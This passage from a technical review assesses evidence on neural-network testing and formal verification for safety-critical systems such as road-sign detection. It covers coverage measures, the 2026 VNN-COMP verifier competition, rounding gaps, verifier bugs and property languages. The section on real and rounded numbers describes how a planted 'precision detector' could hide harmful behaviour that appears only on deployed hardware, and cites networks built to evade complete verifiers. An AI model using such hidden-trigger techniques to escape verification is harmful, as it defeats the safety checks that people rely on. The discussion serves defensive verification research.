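Ren and colleagues provide some evidence that coverage measures variety. They compared varied texts with sets made by slightly altering a small sample of them many times. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, and results were similar for text generation. They also compared a small set of texts from one class, a larger set from one class, and a set of that larger size drawn from two classes. Coverage ranked these in the expected order in 30 of 33 comparisons. NLC ranked the altered sets less reliably than most other coverage measures did.

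The expected order in the comparison of altered texts is open to dispute. Ren and colleagues adapted it from the evaluation of NLC, which used noisy copies of 100 photographs. Kim and colleagues had challenged that original version by comparing the pattern of neuron activity for such copies with the pattern for the full CIFAR-10 test set. The difference was nearly 200 times smaller when they chose the 100 photographs at random than when all 100 came from one group of similar images. Copies that look repetitive to a person may therefore have quite varied effects on a network. The comparison of one class with two is more convincing, because a set with two kinds of text is plainly more varied in a way that matters to its users.

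The evidence that coverage can guide test generation is moderately encouraging. Ren and colleagues made random changes to produce 10,000 altered texts, of which 1,589 caused errors. Fuzzing guided by neuron coverage alone produced 1,604 errors, hardly more than random changes did. Fuzzing guided by boundary coverage produced 1,815, and fuzzing guided by a combination of three criteria produced 2,045, or 29% more than random changes.

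This comparison gives each method the same number of texts rather than the same computing time. The run with three criteria took about 265 seconds, but Ren and colleagues give no time for the random run. Random changes would need about 2,870 more texts to match the combined method if they kept causing errors at the same rate. A team should therefore find out how long those extra texts would take before it spends computing time on coverage calculations.

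### How to test a threshold

A regulator who wants to write "at least 80%" into a standard needs a coverage threshold, though a team that uses coverage only to look for gaps does not. Guo and colleagues still listed the link between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge in 2025. The results from 2026 do not establish that link, so MV02 remains unsolved.

Kim and colleagues suggest part of a suitable experiment. They recommend test sets that grow step by step, each containing the one before, because nobody can dispute that the larger set is at least as strong. They also recommend a variety of real or planted faults. With the control for size that Chen and colleagues used, the experiment could proceed as follows:

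1. Researchers collect many models with known faults, and leave out any fault that even a very large pool of tests cannot detect.
2. They draw growing test sets from the pool, and record the coverage and the share of faults detected at each step.
3. They compare test sets of equal size but different coverage, including sets chosen at random. If coverage makes no difference here, a minimum number of tests would be just as good a rule.
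4. If coverage does help, they look for a level above which further tests rarely detect new faults.
5. They check that level on other models, with faults that played no part in choosing it.

The last step would need a fair number of faults. Suppose the rule is that tests with 80% coverage detect at least 95% of faults. By the same calculation as the zero-failure bound, the tests would have to detect all of 59 randomly chosen faults to support the rule with 95% confidence. Even then, the rule would apply only to models and faults like those in the experiment. A threshold that worked for classifiers of small photographs would need a new check before use in a car's sign detector.

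## Does a proof hold for the deployed model, and for models of what size?

A proof needs no coverage threshold because it covers every input in its region. But it helps a car maker only if a verifier can complete it for a network large enough to recognise road signs, and it still holds when the network runs on the car's computer.

### Results of the 2026 competition

The best evidence about model size comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition between neural network verifiers. Eleven teams took part in 2026, and the organisers ran their 13 tools on cloud machines of equal cost.

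Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample, loses 150 for an incorrect answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time or returns "unknown". The organisers group related instances into benchmarks and scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, which keeps benchmarks with many instances from counting more than those with few.

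Ladner and colleagues report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The percentage counts each instance equally, and nearly a third of the instances come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 safeNLP instances and 91% of the rest.

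The results also depend on expertise, because the developers choose the settings for their own tools. One entrant, SuperSimple, gives an idea of what a team without specialists could achieve. It runs a standard attack, then tries to prove the property with linear relaxation and no splitting. It solved 1,551 instances, or 46%.

Verifiers have improved on small networks. The original checks of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve each of the competition's 186 ACAS Xu instances within 116 seconds. Seven tools solved every instance from Collins Aerospace, whose networks estimate the remaining life of aircraft components and have at most 262,000 parameters.

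### Why the number of parameters misleads

The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but this does not mean that verifiers can handle any network up to that size. The winner solved every instance for it and left many unsolved for networks a small fraction as large:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
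| cGAN (generated pictures of a vehicle ahead) | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

One reason is the size of the input region. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, although others allow every pixel to change. The cGAN networks are large but have only five inputs, so a verifier can divide their input space into small pieces much more easily than the space of all photographs.

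Results also depend on the time limit, which averaged 20 minutes per instance for VGGNet-16 and was 100 seconds for the transformers. The transformer benchmark also excludes instances that a basic method could prove or for which an attack found a counterexample. The winner's 123 out of 200 is therefore a result on deliberately hard cases, and does not show that verifiers fail on 38% of all properties of such networks.

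Even two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ in difficulty. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, present a tool, ReluSplitter, that rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs can change state within the input region. To see how this is possible, suppose the sum x entering a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3. The ReLU is always active and simply returns x. On this range, the expression

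ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(2 − x) + 2

also equals x, but both of its ReLUs change state at x = 2, so a verifier may have to consider them separately. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances in the ReluSplitter benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks. SuperSimple solved 52.

The benchmark closest to the road-sign example had the least encouraging results. Its networks recognise German traffic signs and restrict weights, activations or both to +1 and −1, which saves memory and energy on a small computer. The winning tool found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the other nine. Better verifiers could not have proved those 36 properties, because they are false, so the manufacturer of such a network would need to retrain it.

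### Networks trained to be provable

Developers can make proofs easier by training a network to reduce a provable limit on its error, which researchers call certified training. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy in the table is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved that no permitted change alters the answer:

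| Data and permitted change per pixel | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
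| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Only 5% of the 60,000 tasks (2,994) timed out, but they used almost 35 days of computing time without producing an answer.

Because of the timeouts, we also can't tell from these results which network is more robust. In the first two rows, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the normal one. But if all the unfinished properties were true, the wide network's certified accuracy would rise to 74.61% and the normal network's to 72.62%.

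With a permitted change of 8/255, more computing time would hardly raise the normal network's certified accuracy. It is almost 22 percentage points below the network's standard accuracy, and timeouts could account for at most 1.34 points of that gap. For about a fifth of the test images, the network gives the right answer but a permitted change can make it wrong. Its standard accuracy of 57% would also rule it out for most safety-related uses. Certified training makes a network easier to verify, but these networks are still far from being both accurate and provably robust.

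### What the competition counts as solved

The organisers do not know the right answer for most instances in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample. A claimed proof therefore counts as correct unless a counterexample refutes it.

SobolBox, another entrant, samples a network's inputs and searches around the most extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds, even though it has not calculated a bound that covers every input. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still received credit for 204 of them and was penalized for only two answers in the whole main track.

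A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, 77 more than the competition's winner, and received full marks. However, the benchmark's proposers warn that their instances may not expose an unsound verifier, because they removed most of the instances that had counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Its 200 proofs may all be valid, but the competition's results are not enough to confirm it.

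### Real numbers and rounded ones

A proof can also be correct for the network that the verifier analysed and wrong for the one in the car. Most verifiers reason about an ideal network that calculates with real numbers. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so it can store 2^24 (16,777,216) but not 2^24 + 1. As a result,

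(2^24 + 1) − 2^24

is 1 in exact arithmetic and in the more precise 64-bit format, but 0 in the 32-bit format. Slides by Continental (2026), the car-parts manufacturer, describe this sum as a "precision detector". Somebody could build it into a network and connect it to a harmful response that appears only in the car. A verifier that uses 64-bit numbers would then analyse behaviour that the car's 32-bit computer does not reproduce.

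The order of additions matters as well. Here are two ways to add the same three numbers in the 64-bit format, with the interval that a verifier would calculate if it followed the same order:

| Calculation | Rounded result | Verifier's interval |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | exactly 2^53 + 2 |

Suppose the verifier adds the two ones first, but the car's computer starts with the large number. The computer gets 2^53, which lies outside the verifier's interval. So a verifier can allow for its own rounding and still calculate a bound that the deployed network breaks. ONNX, the standard file format for networks in the competition, does not specify the order of operations, and a graphics processor may use a different order from an ordinary processor.

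Researchers have exploited such differences. In 2020, Jia and Rinard found inputs for which a complete verifier's robustness claims about a trained network were wrong. Zombori and colleagues then constructed networks with hidden behaviour that a complete verifier missed. Later attacks used components that detect the precision and order of arithmetic operations, and they succeeded against every verifier tested.

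Rounding can also break a property without any attacker. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use instead of the ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic, x/(1 + x) rises as x rises, for positive x. In 32-bit arithmetic it can fall slightly: x = 15 gives 0.9375, but x = 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. A proof in exact arithmetic that a network's output never falls as an input rises could therefore fail for the deployed network, though the drop in this example is tiny.

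It is less clear how often rounding changes a safety-relevant result in networks not designed to exploit it. Manino and colleagues translated some competition networks into C and checked whether the known counterexamples to 208 false properties still worked. For all but two properties, at least one did. This suggests that the problem is rare, but the test covered only counterexamples, and there is no similar count of proofs that fail after translation.

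### Verifying the code instead

Engineers could avoid this gap by verifying the program that will run. Software verifiers already analyse ordinary C programs and can follow a computer's rounding rules exactly. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 C programs, ranging from single functions to complete networks of up to 170,000 parameters, and gave each tool 15 minutes of processor time per program. The researchers knew most of the correct answers in advance, in some cases because they had tried every possible 32-bit input.

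On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%, so about a fifth of their answers were wrong. They could not reliably analyse more than one layer of a network at a time. Some had trouble with mathematical functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, but supplying explicit code for these functions made little difference.

Repeated testing seems to improve the tools. They improved considerably between 2023 and 2024, after Manino and colleagues released an earlier version of their test collection, and moderately after they released the current one. For now, a team has to choose between a verifier that can handle millions of parameters but does not model the details of the code, and one that models those details but can handle very little of the network, and neither could prove much about a road-sign detector as it runs in the car.

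### Mistakes in the verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program, and *DelBugV* (2023) points out that a bug can make it return wrong answers even when its algorithm is sound. Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the main track in 2026. Agate had the most, 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58, in both cases mostly on safeNLP. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark designed to expose unsound verifiers, and without that penalty it would have placed first there. It scored 440 points with 59 correct answers, while vibecheck, which came second overall, scored 530 with 53 correct answers and no errors.

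These totals include reported violations for which the tool supplied no valid counterexample. Such mistakes waste time, but an engineer can detect them by running the network on the supposed counterexample. A false proof is more dangerous because it can't be checked so easily.

Testers used to look for false proofs mainly by comparing verifiers. *DeepGalaxy* (2022) generates variations of a network and a property, and reports a bug if one verifier's answer differs from the others'. DelBugV settles a disagreement by running the network on the proposed counterexample. If the counterexample is genuine, the other verifier's proof is false. Comparing verifiers works only if at least one of them finds the counterexample, so it cannot detect a mistake that they all share.

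For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained networks to have known counterexamples that standard attacks fail to find. A verifier that claims a proof for such an instance is certainly wrong. *SoundnessBench* reports that its 206 instances of this kind exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, the verifier that DeepCert used for its proofs about haze. All three tools are well established, so a tool's reputation is not enough reason to trust its proofs. However, the networks are fairly small, and stronger attacks may eventually find the hidden counterexamples.

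In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) mathematically construct instances whose robustness they know in advance. This lets a tester measure how often a verifier misses a true property and how often it accepts a false one. Their tests exposed an implementation bug in widely used verifiers and several problems with numerical tolerances. They also compared five verifiers and found that different instances strained different parts, such as the calculation of bounds or the search through cases. Developers can use these results to decide what to fix, but passing every test would not prove that a verifier is free of bugs.

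### A verifier written mostly by AI

Vibecheck raises the question of trust in a new form because Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created the verifier in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Its name comes from "vibe coding", producing software by instructing an AI model, often without reading all of the code. Vibecheck combines most of the established methods, including linear relaxation, star sets and integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers describe as "maybe new".

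It solved 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than the winner, and received no penalties. Bak also helps run the competition, but so do developers of several other tools, and the organisers publish the result files and scoring scripts.

This is an impressive result, because other leading tools are the product of years of research. It is also good evidence from testing that vibecheck is reliable. The clearest evidence comes from SAT ReLU, a benchmark that encodes logical formulas as networks so that the organisers know every answer. Vibecheck answered all 100 instances correctly, which by the zero-failure bound supports an error rate below about 3% on similar instances, with 95% confidence. A manufacturer who wants a mathematical guarantee for a safety-critical network would need more than test results, whether a person or an AI model wrote the verifier.

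### Stricter rules for counterexamples

The organisers changed their rules in 2026 to deal with rounding. Earlier rules allowed a tolerance when judging violations, so two contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct. Suppose a property requires an output of at least 0, the smallest possible output is 0.00005, and the tolerance is 0.0001. One tool correctly proves the property. Another returns the input that gives 0.00005, and the judges accept it as a violation because it is within the tolerance.

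A counterexample must now satisfy the conditions on the input exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output clearly breaks the property, every tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample keeps its points, but the others lose nothing.

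This makes the judgement repeatable, but ONNX Runtime rounds its results too. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline counterexample could be valid on one system and invalid on another. The rule also provides no check on a proof when nobody has found a counterexample.

The competition has also introduced a stricter language for writing properties, VNN-LIB 2.0. The previous version had no precisely defined syntax, so each developer wrote their own program to read it, and the tools accepted slightly different forms. A verifier that misread a property could have produced a valid proof of the wrong statement. The new version reduces this risk with a formal grammar and standard programs for reading it, but an engineer must still write the right property.

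### Proofs that another program can check

A better defence against false proofs is to have the verifier output a record of its proof steps, called a proof certificate, that a separate, simpler program can check. A counterexample needs no separate certificate because anyone can check it by running the model on it.

For the earlier example f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − x, the certificate could list Reluplex's two cases, with the ReLU active or inactive, and the contradiction that rules out a violation in each. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that each contradiction follows. It can use exact fractions, so rounding in the verifier no longer matters. The check also doesn't depend on how the verifier found the cases or who wrote the verifier, so certificates are especially attractive for a program like vibecheck.

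Certificates can be very large, because a proof about a large network may need a huge number of cases and the verifier has to record all of them in enough detail for the checker. The 2026 rules did not require certificates for proofs, and Ladner and colleagues describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal. Users would still have to trust the checker, although a short program is easier to inspect than a verifier. Even with a certificate, a proof that assumes real-number arithmetic does not cover a network that rounds its results.

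### Verified libraries

Engineers can also prove that the verification software itself is correct. Ashmore and colleagues included proofs about machine-learning libraries among the formal methods in their survey. A current example is TorchLean, a library written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. According to *Verification*, part of LeanDojo's documentation, an engineer writes or imports a network, and the library converts it into a graph of basic operations. The library then calculates bounds on that graph with interval arithmetic or CROWN. Theorems guarantee that the bounds are valid for a supported set of operations.

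If the engineer instead imports a result from α,β-CROWN, the library labels it as an external result whose correctness the user has to assume, so a reviewer can see where the proof ends. Code that runs on a graphics processor also lies outside the Lean proofs, and the theorems do not yet cover every operation an engineer might want to use. A correct library also does not make a network safe, because it can run a badly trained network perfectly.

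### From the verified network to the car

Before installing a network, manufacturers often quantise it, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time. This changes the weights, so a proof about the original network does not automatically apply to the installed one. It also increases rounding errors. For example, Google's 16-bit format, BFloat16, keeps eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 comes out as 256.

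A proof can survive these changes if it leaves enough room. Suppose a verifier proves that the score for "stop" is at least 0.3 above every other score throughout a region. If no score in the car differs from the verified one by more than 0.1, "stop" can lose at most 0.1 and another label can gain at most 0.1, so "stop" still wins. In general, the proof carries over if

proved margin > 2 × largest difference between the scores

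The engineers would have to prove the limit on the difference for the whole region, since a few test images might miss the worst case. NNV3's proofs about uncertain weights are a step toward such a proof, although the experiment with 8-bit rounding accounted for the rounding in only one layer.

Alternatively, the engineers can verify the quantised network itself, as the competition's tools tried to do for the traffic-sign networks. They would still have to trust that the car's software performs the operations in the order the proof assumes, and that the processor calculates as specified. Continental's slides describe a forthcoming verifier whose bounds hold despite differences in the order of operations, which would remove the first assumption. Until such tools can handle large networks, engineers can keep the software version, number format and processor fixed, and repeat their tests on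 the car's own computer. Those tests may expose a serious mismatch, but they cannot extend the proof to untested inputs.

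## Do the tests and properties express what the system needs?

Even a correct proof about the exact software in a car helps only if the proven property expresses the requirement. Tests have the same weakness. For example, a program that adds snow to a photograph of a road sign may produce a picture in which nobody could read the sign. Some researchers value standard mathematical properties whatever the application, while others want every test and property to start from a real-world condition.

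### What local robustness assumes

An engineer who uses local robustness to represent a safety requirement assumes that inputs a short distance apart have much the same meaning (proximity) and that the right answer stays the same within that distance (smoothness).

Smoothness conflicts with any requirement that contains a threshold. If a car must brake for any obstacle closer than 10 metres, its decision has to change between 10.01 and 9.99 metres, so a property that forbids the change contradicts the requirement.

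For images, the weak point is measuring proximity by changes in pixel values. Proofs about photographs often allow pixels to change by only 0.004 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a camera moves slightly and shifts the picture by one pixel, some pixels along a sharp edge between black and white change by 1. The shifted picture has the same meaning but lies far outside the region that the proof covers.

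The region consists mostly of pictures that no camera would take. A CIFAR-10 photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers. If each number either rises or falls by the full limit, there are 2^3072 combinations, or about 10^925. Two of these make the picture uniformly brighter or uniformly darker, and nearly all the others add faint speckle. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) add in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* that a change such as snowfall is hard to describe with a simple formula. A larger limit would include more real changes, but Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *NLP Verification* that it can also include images distorted beyond recognition, for which no answer is right.

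Defenders of local robustness reply that it is a necessary minimum, because a network that changes its answer in response to invisible noise has learned something wrong about road signs. They can also check it without a model of driving, using only a labelled photograph and a distance. Even Wu and colleagues, who want more realistic properties, accept that local robustness is useful against attackers.

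This reply is persuasive for security and small sensor errors. It is much weaker for weather, because DeepCert showed that the network with the better robustness limit can be the worse one in haze. A team also has to justify the distance it chooses, for example by measuring the noise in the car's camera.

### Three attempts to give the region a meaning

Three benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition define the input region by a real-world change instead of an arbitrary distance, and each has a different drawback.

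In MetaRoom, networks recognise 20 kinds of indoor object, and their answer must not change when a robot's camera moves. MetaRoom uses a dense three-dimensional scan to calculate what the camera would see during the move, and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier has to cover every image between those limits, including combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces, so a counterexample may be an image the camera could never capture.

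The moves are also tiny. Ladner and colleagues give examples of 0.00001 metres along one axis and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A proof for 0.00001 metres in either direction spans 0.00002 metres, so a team would need 50,000 proofs to cover one metre. At the competition's average time limit of about three and a half minutes per problem, these could take up to four months. MetaRoom's property has a clear physical meaning, but it covers less movement than a robot's vibration would probably cause.

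Wu and colleagues allow larger changes by learning them from data. They train a generator, G, that turns an image into altered versions of itself, with a few numbers z controlling the alteration. The property is

for every z with |z| ≤ δ, classifier(G(image, z)) = correct label

They join the generator and classifier into a single network, so the verifier searches over z instead of pixels. The competition uses 72 such problems, in which the generator slants handwritten digits.

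A proof then covers only the alterations the generator can produce. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the generator's quality. If the proof fails, an engineer can inspect the counterexample to see whether the classifier misread a good image or the generator made a bad one. A successful proof leaves no image to inspect, so a kind of snow the generator never learned could go unnoticed. The generator also scales z separately for each image, so the same δ might mean heavy snow on one sign and light snow on another.

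Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that a well-trained generator will, with high probability, produce an image within a small distance β of a real altered image. The real image may still lie just outside the set that the proof covers. A proof that also allowed any further change of size up to β would include the real image, so an ordinary distance limit is still useful here.

The third benchmark, safeNLP, covers text classifiers, such as one that decides whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. A language model first converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers that should be similar for sentences with similar meanings. Casadio and colleagues, who created the benchmark, generate variants of a sentence by misspelling, changing or rephrasing it, and put a box around the variants' embeddings. The classifier must give the same answer for every point in the box.

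They compared such boxes with simple cubes around each sentence. The table shows what share of 144,500 generated variants fell inside the regions, and the largest share of regions that a verifier called ERAN proved for any of the networks they trained to be robust:

| Region around each sentence | Variants inside | Regions proved |
|---|---|---|
| Cube extending 0.005 in each direction | 1.95% | 98.22% |
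| Cube extending 0.05 in each direction | 38.47% | 0.12% |
| Box around variants with changed words | 47.67% | 10.75% |

ERAN proved nearly all the small cubes, but they contained hardly any sentences. The boxes did better than the large cubes in both columns at similar volume, and the complete verifier Marabou raised the share of boxes proved to 45%. In a later experiment that included rephrased sentences, the boxes that Marabou proved contained 22% of the variants for this task and 71% for recognising medical questions. Programs generated all these variants, so the figures do not measure how many questions from real users would fall inside the proved boxes.

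A box may also contain a sentence with a different meaning. A language model asked to rephrase a question about whether the chatbot was human suggested "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If that sentence's embedding falls inside a proved box, the classifier is certain to misclassify it. Casadio and colleagues found variants from the wrong class in at most 3 of 3,400 boxes. However, when two people checked 50 of the model's rephrasings for this task, they judged that only 78% and 70% still belonged to the original class. The competition winner's perfect score on safeNLP is therefore good evidence about how it handles boxes, but whether those boxes contain only sentences with the intended meaning needs separate evidence.

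### From metres to network inputs

Even if a network's inputs are physical measurements, somebody has to translate a requirement about the world into limits on numbers. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, call the lack of a practical way to connect the two the embedding gap. Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a changing cross-wind. A small network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line, r and s, and returns a change in sideways velocity, c. The network works with inputs from 0 to 1, so the software converts the readings first:

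x0 = (r + 4)/8 and x1 = (s + 4)/8

The requirement then takes three forms:

| Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole car | If the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres, the car never leaves the road |
| Controller, in metres | If r and s are between −3.25 and 3.25, then −1.25 < c + 2r − s < 1.25 |
| Network, in converted units | If x0 and x1 are between 0.09375 and 0.90625, then 2.75 < c + 16·x0 − 8·x1 < 5.25 |

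The 3.25 is half the road's width plus the largest sensor error. Daggitt and colleagues used Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that any controller that stays within the limits in metres keeps the car on the road. Their specification language, Vehicle, automatically translates those limits into converted units, and Marabou checks whether the network satisfies them.

An engineer can easily make a mistake when doing this translation by hand. For example, they might assume that the network's inputs run from −1 to 1 and set the upper limit at 3.25/4, or 0.8125. That corresponds to a reading of only 2.5 metres, so even a correct proof would not cover the readings nearest one edge of the road. With Vehicle, the engineer writes the property once, in metres, and a road-safety expert can check it without understanding the network. Vehicle also turns the same property into a measure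 of error for training, so the developers don't have to write it again.

This is progress on challenge MV04, mapping requirements to the features of a model's input, at least when the inputs are measurements. For a camera, an engineer would also have to write the function that converts a road scene into pixels. Someone also still has to find out whether the wind on a real road ever shifts by more than 1.

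VNN-LIB 2.0, the competition's stricter property language, deals with a later step. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define exactly which mathematical question each property poses, and allow a property to compare several networks, or several runs of one network. Suppose f(d) is the braking force when an obstacle is d metres away, and the car must never brake less for a closer obstacle:

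for all distances a ≤ b, f(a) ≥ f(b)

This property needs two runs of the same network. The previous version of the language allowed only one network with one input and one output, so engineers had to merge two copies into a file different from the one they would install in the car. The new version can also relate a network to a retrained or quantised copy. Users must state which type of number they mean, and choosing "real" explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding, so a reviewer can see that assumption.

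All 24 benchmarks in the competition's main track had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, although the tools used the old version when they could not interpret something in the new one. VNN-LIB 2.0 makes a property precise, but it does not ensure that the property is relevant to the system. The language still identifies an input by its position, such as X[0,2], and a person has to know that this number is, for example, a distance in metres.

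### Are the generated tests valid?

Test generators face the same problem of meaning. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, studied five programs that generate images a classifier gets wrong. They asked 220 people to judge the images, two per image. An image was valid if a person could confidently assign it to one of the classifier's classes. It also had to keep its original label, because if a program changes a 5 into a 6, a classifier that reads it as "6" is correct.

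The results for photographs of house numbers were poor. The last column multiplies the other two to estimate how many of the reported failures were real:

| Generator | Valid | Valid images that kept their label | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| Sinvad | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 5% |

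A developer who trusted Sinvad's results would have spent most of the time checking correct answers. The figures exclude about a quarter of the images, because the two people disagreed about whether they were valid. A much larger share of valid images, at least 83%, kept their labels in a test on larger photographs of everyday objects. But that test used only 20 images per generator, all meant to show pizza.

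The way these programs search helps to explain why labels change. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, describe a search that repeatedly alters an image to reduce

(confidence in the expected class) − (highest confidence in any other class)

The search succeeds when this falls below zero, which can happen if it finds a 5 that the classifier misreads or if it turns the 5 into a 6.

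Small pixel changes, such as those DLFuzz makes, avoid much of this problem. People judged at least 96% of DLFuzz's images valid on every data set. However, Riccio and Tonella consider such changes more relevant to attacks than to ordinary use, because they rarely occur in the field. These images may therefore be the least informative about how a model handles weather, even though people recognise them most easily.

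Automatic checks cannot yet replace human judges. Two programs that compare an image with the training data rated 84% of the generated images valid and matched human judgments 78% of the time. But they rejected almost all of DeepJanus's images of house numbers, though people accepted 61% of them, and accepted all of Sinvad's images of everyday objects, though people accepted only 60%.

Maryam and colleagues compared three types of image generator on five tasks, with 364 human assessors. Simple generators were good enough for handwritten digits, but on more complex photographs, diffusion models produced up to 80% more valid images that kept their label. The same search program works with all three types, which is a step towards the general framework for synthetic tests called for in challenge MV05, though the study covered only image classifiers. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test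 Case Generation* (2026) still uses human evaluators to judge realism and labels, and also counts the images they are unsure about. A team should plan for people to check at least a sample of the generated images.

### Comparing the evidence with the road

Simulated failures need to be compared with the physical world because a simulator only approximates a car's brakes, tyres and camera. In the emergency-braking study by Dreossi and colleagues, the simulated car hit the obstacle at 27 miles per hour but not at 25. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the car needs about 17% more room to stop at 27. Real brakes that were 17% stronger than the simulated ones might prevent that collision, while weaker brakes might let the car crash at 25 as well.

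A team can measure how well simulated results carry over by repeating a random sample of runs with a real car on a test track. The sample should include successful runs as well as failures, because a simulated success that becomes a collision undermines the safety claim, while a failure that doesn't recur only wastes some of the developers' time. If the car repeats 59 simulated successes without a collision, the zero-failure bound supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of simulated successes carry over. A claim of 99.9% at the same confidence would require about 3,000 repeats without a collision.

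A similar comparison could settle much of the dispute about local robustness. Researchers could photograph the same road signs in clear weather, fog and snow. They would use only the clear pictures to calculate each network's robustness limit, run proofs with a learned generator and produce synthetic tests, then check which result best predicts the networks' errors on the fog and snow pictures. If the robustness limit predicted those errors as well as the other two did, its defenders would be right that a team can manage without a model of the domain. Researchers could also use the photographs to check how closely the generator's output matches real snow. For safeNLP, researchers could collect questions from real users and count how many fall inside the proved boxes.

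## Do the results tell people what went wrong and what to change?

A counterexample helps programmers fix conventional software because they can follow the failing input through the code to the faulty line. A neural network's counterexample often has no visible cause. Suppose a verifier finds that a network classifies a slightly speckled photograph of a stop sign as a yield sign. The developers know that the network is wrong about this photograph, but they have no faulty line to correct, and they can't tell from the speckle which pictures to collect for retraining.

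Some argue that developers can remove a failure without understanding it, by adding the image that caused it to the training data or adjusting the weights. Others want a description that a person can act on, such as "the model misses stop signs in snow". Both approaches are relevant to challenges MV07 (using formal counterexamples to improve models) and MV08 (finding general ways to use failures in the next round of training).

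### Counterexample-guided data augmentation

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, create test pictures from written-out scene settings, so every failure comes with a list of its features. They tested squeezeDet, a network that detects cars, as follows:

1. A program chooses 14 settings for a scene, which cover the road, the models and positions of up to three cars, and the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour of the picture.
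2. It pastes the cars onto one of 35 road backgrounds and labels the picture automatically.
3. It runs the network, and counts the picture as a counterexample if precision or recall is below 0.75.
4. It saves each counterexample and enters its features in an error table. The table also includes features that a person has supplied, such as the colour of each car.
5. The developers look for features that many failures share, and the program can then concentrate on similar scenes.
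6. The developers add counterexamples to the training data, retrain the network and repeat the process.

The original network, trained on 1,500 pictures, had precision and recall above 98% on ordinary test pictures. The next table gives results on 750 of its counterexamples that the researchers kept out of training:

| Pictures added to the training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 74.3% |
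| 750 cropped, flipped or blurred copies | 69.1% | 80.8% |
| 750 random counterexamples | 76.3% | 86.7% |
| 250 counterexamples chosen with the error table | 74.9% | 86.6% |

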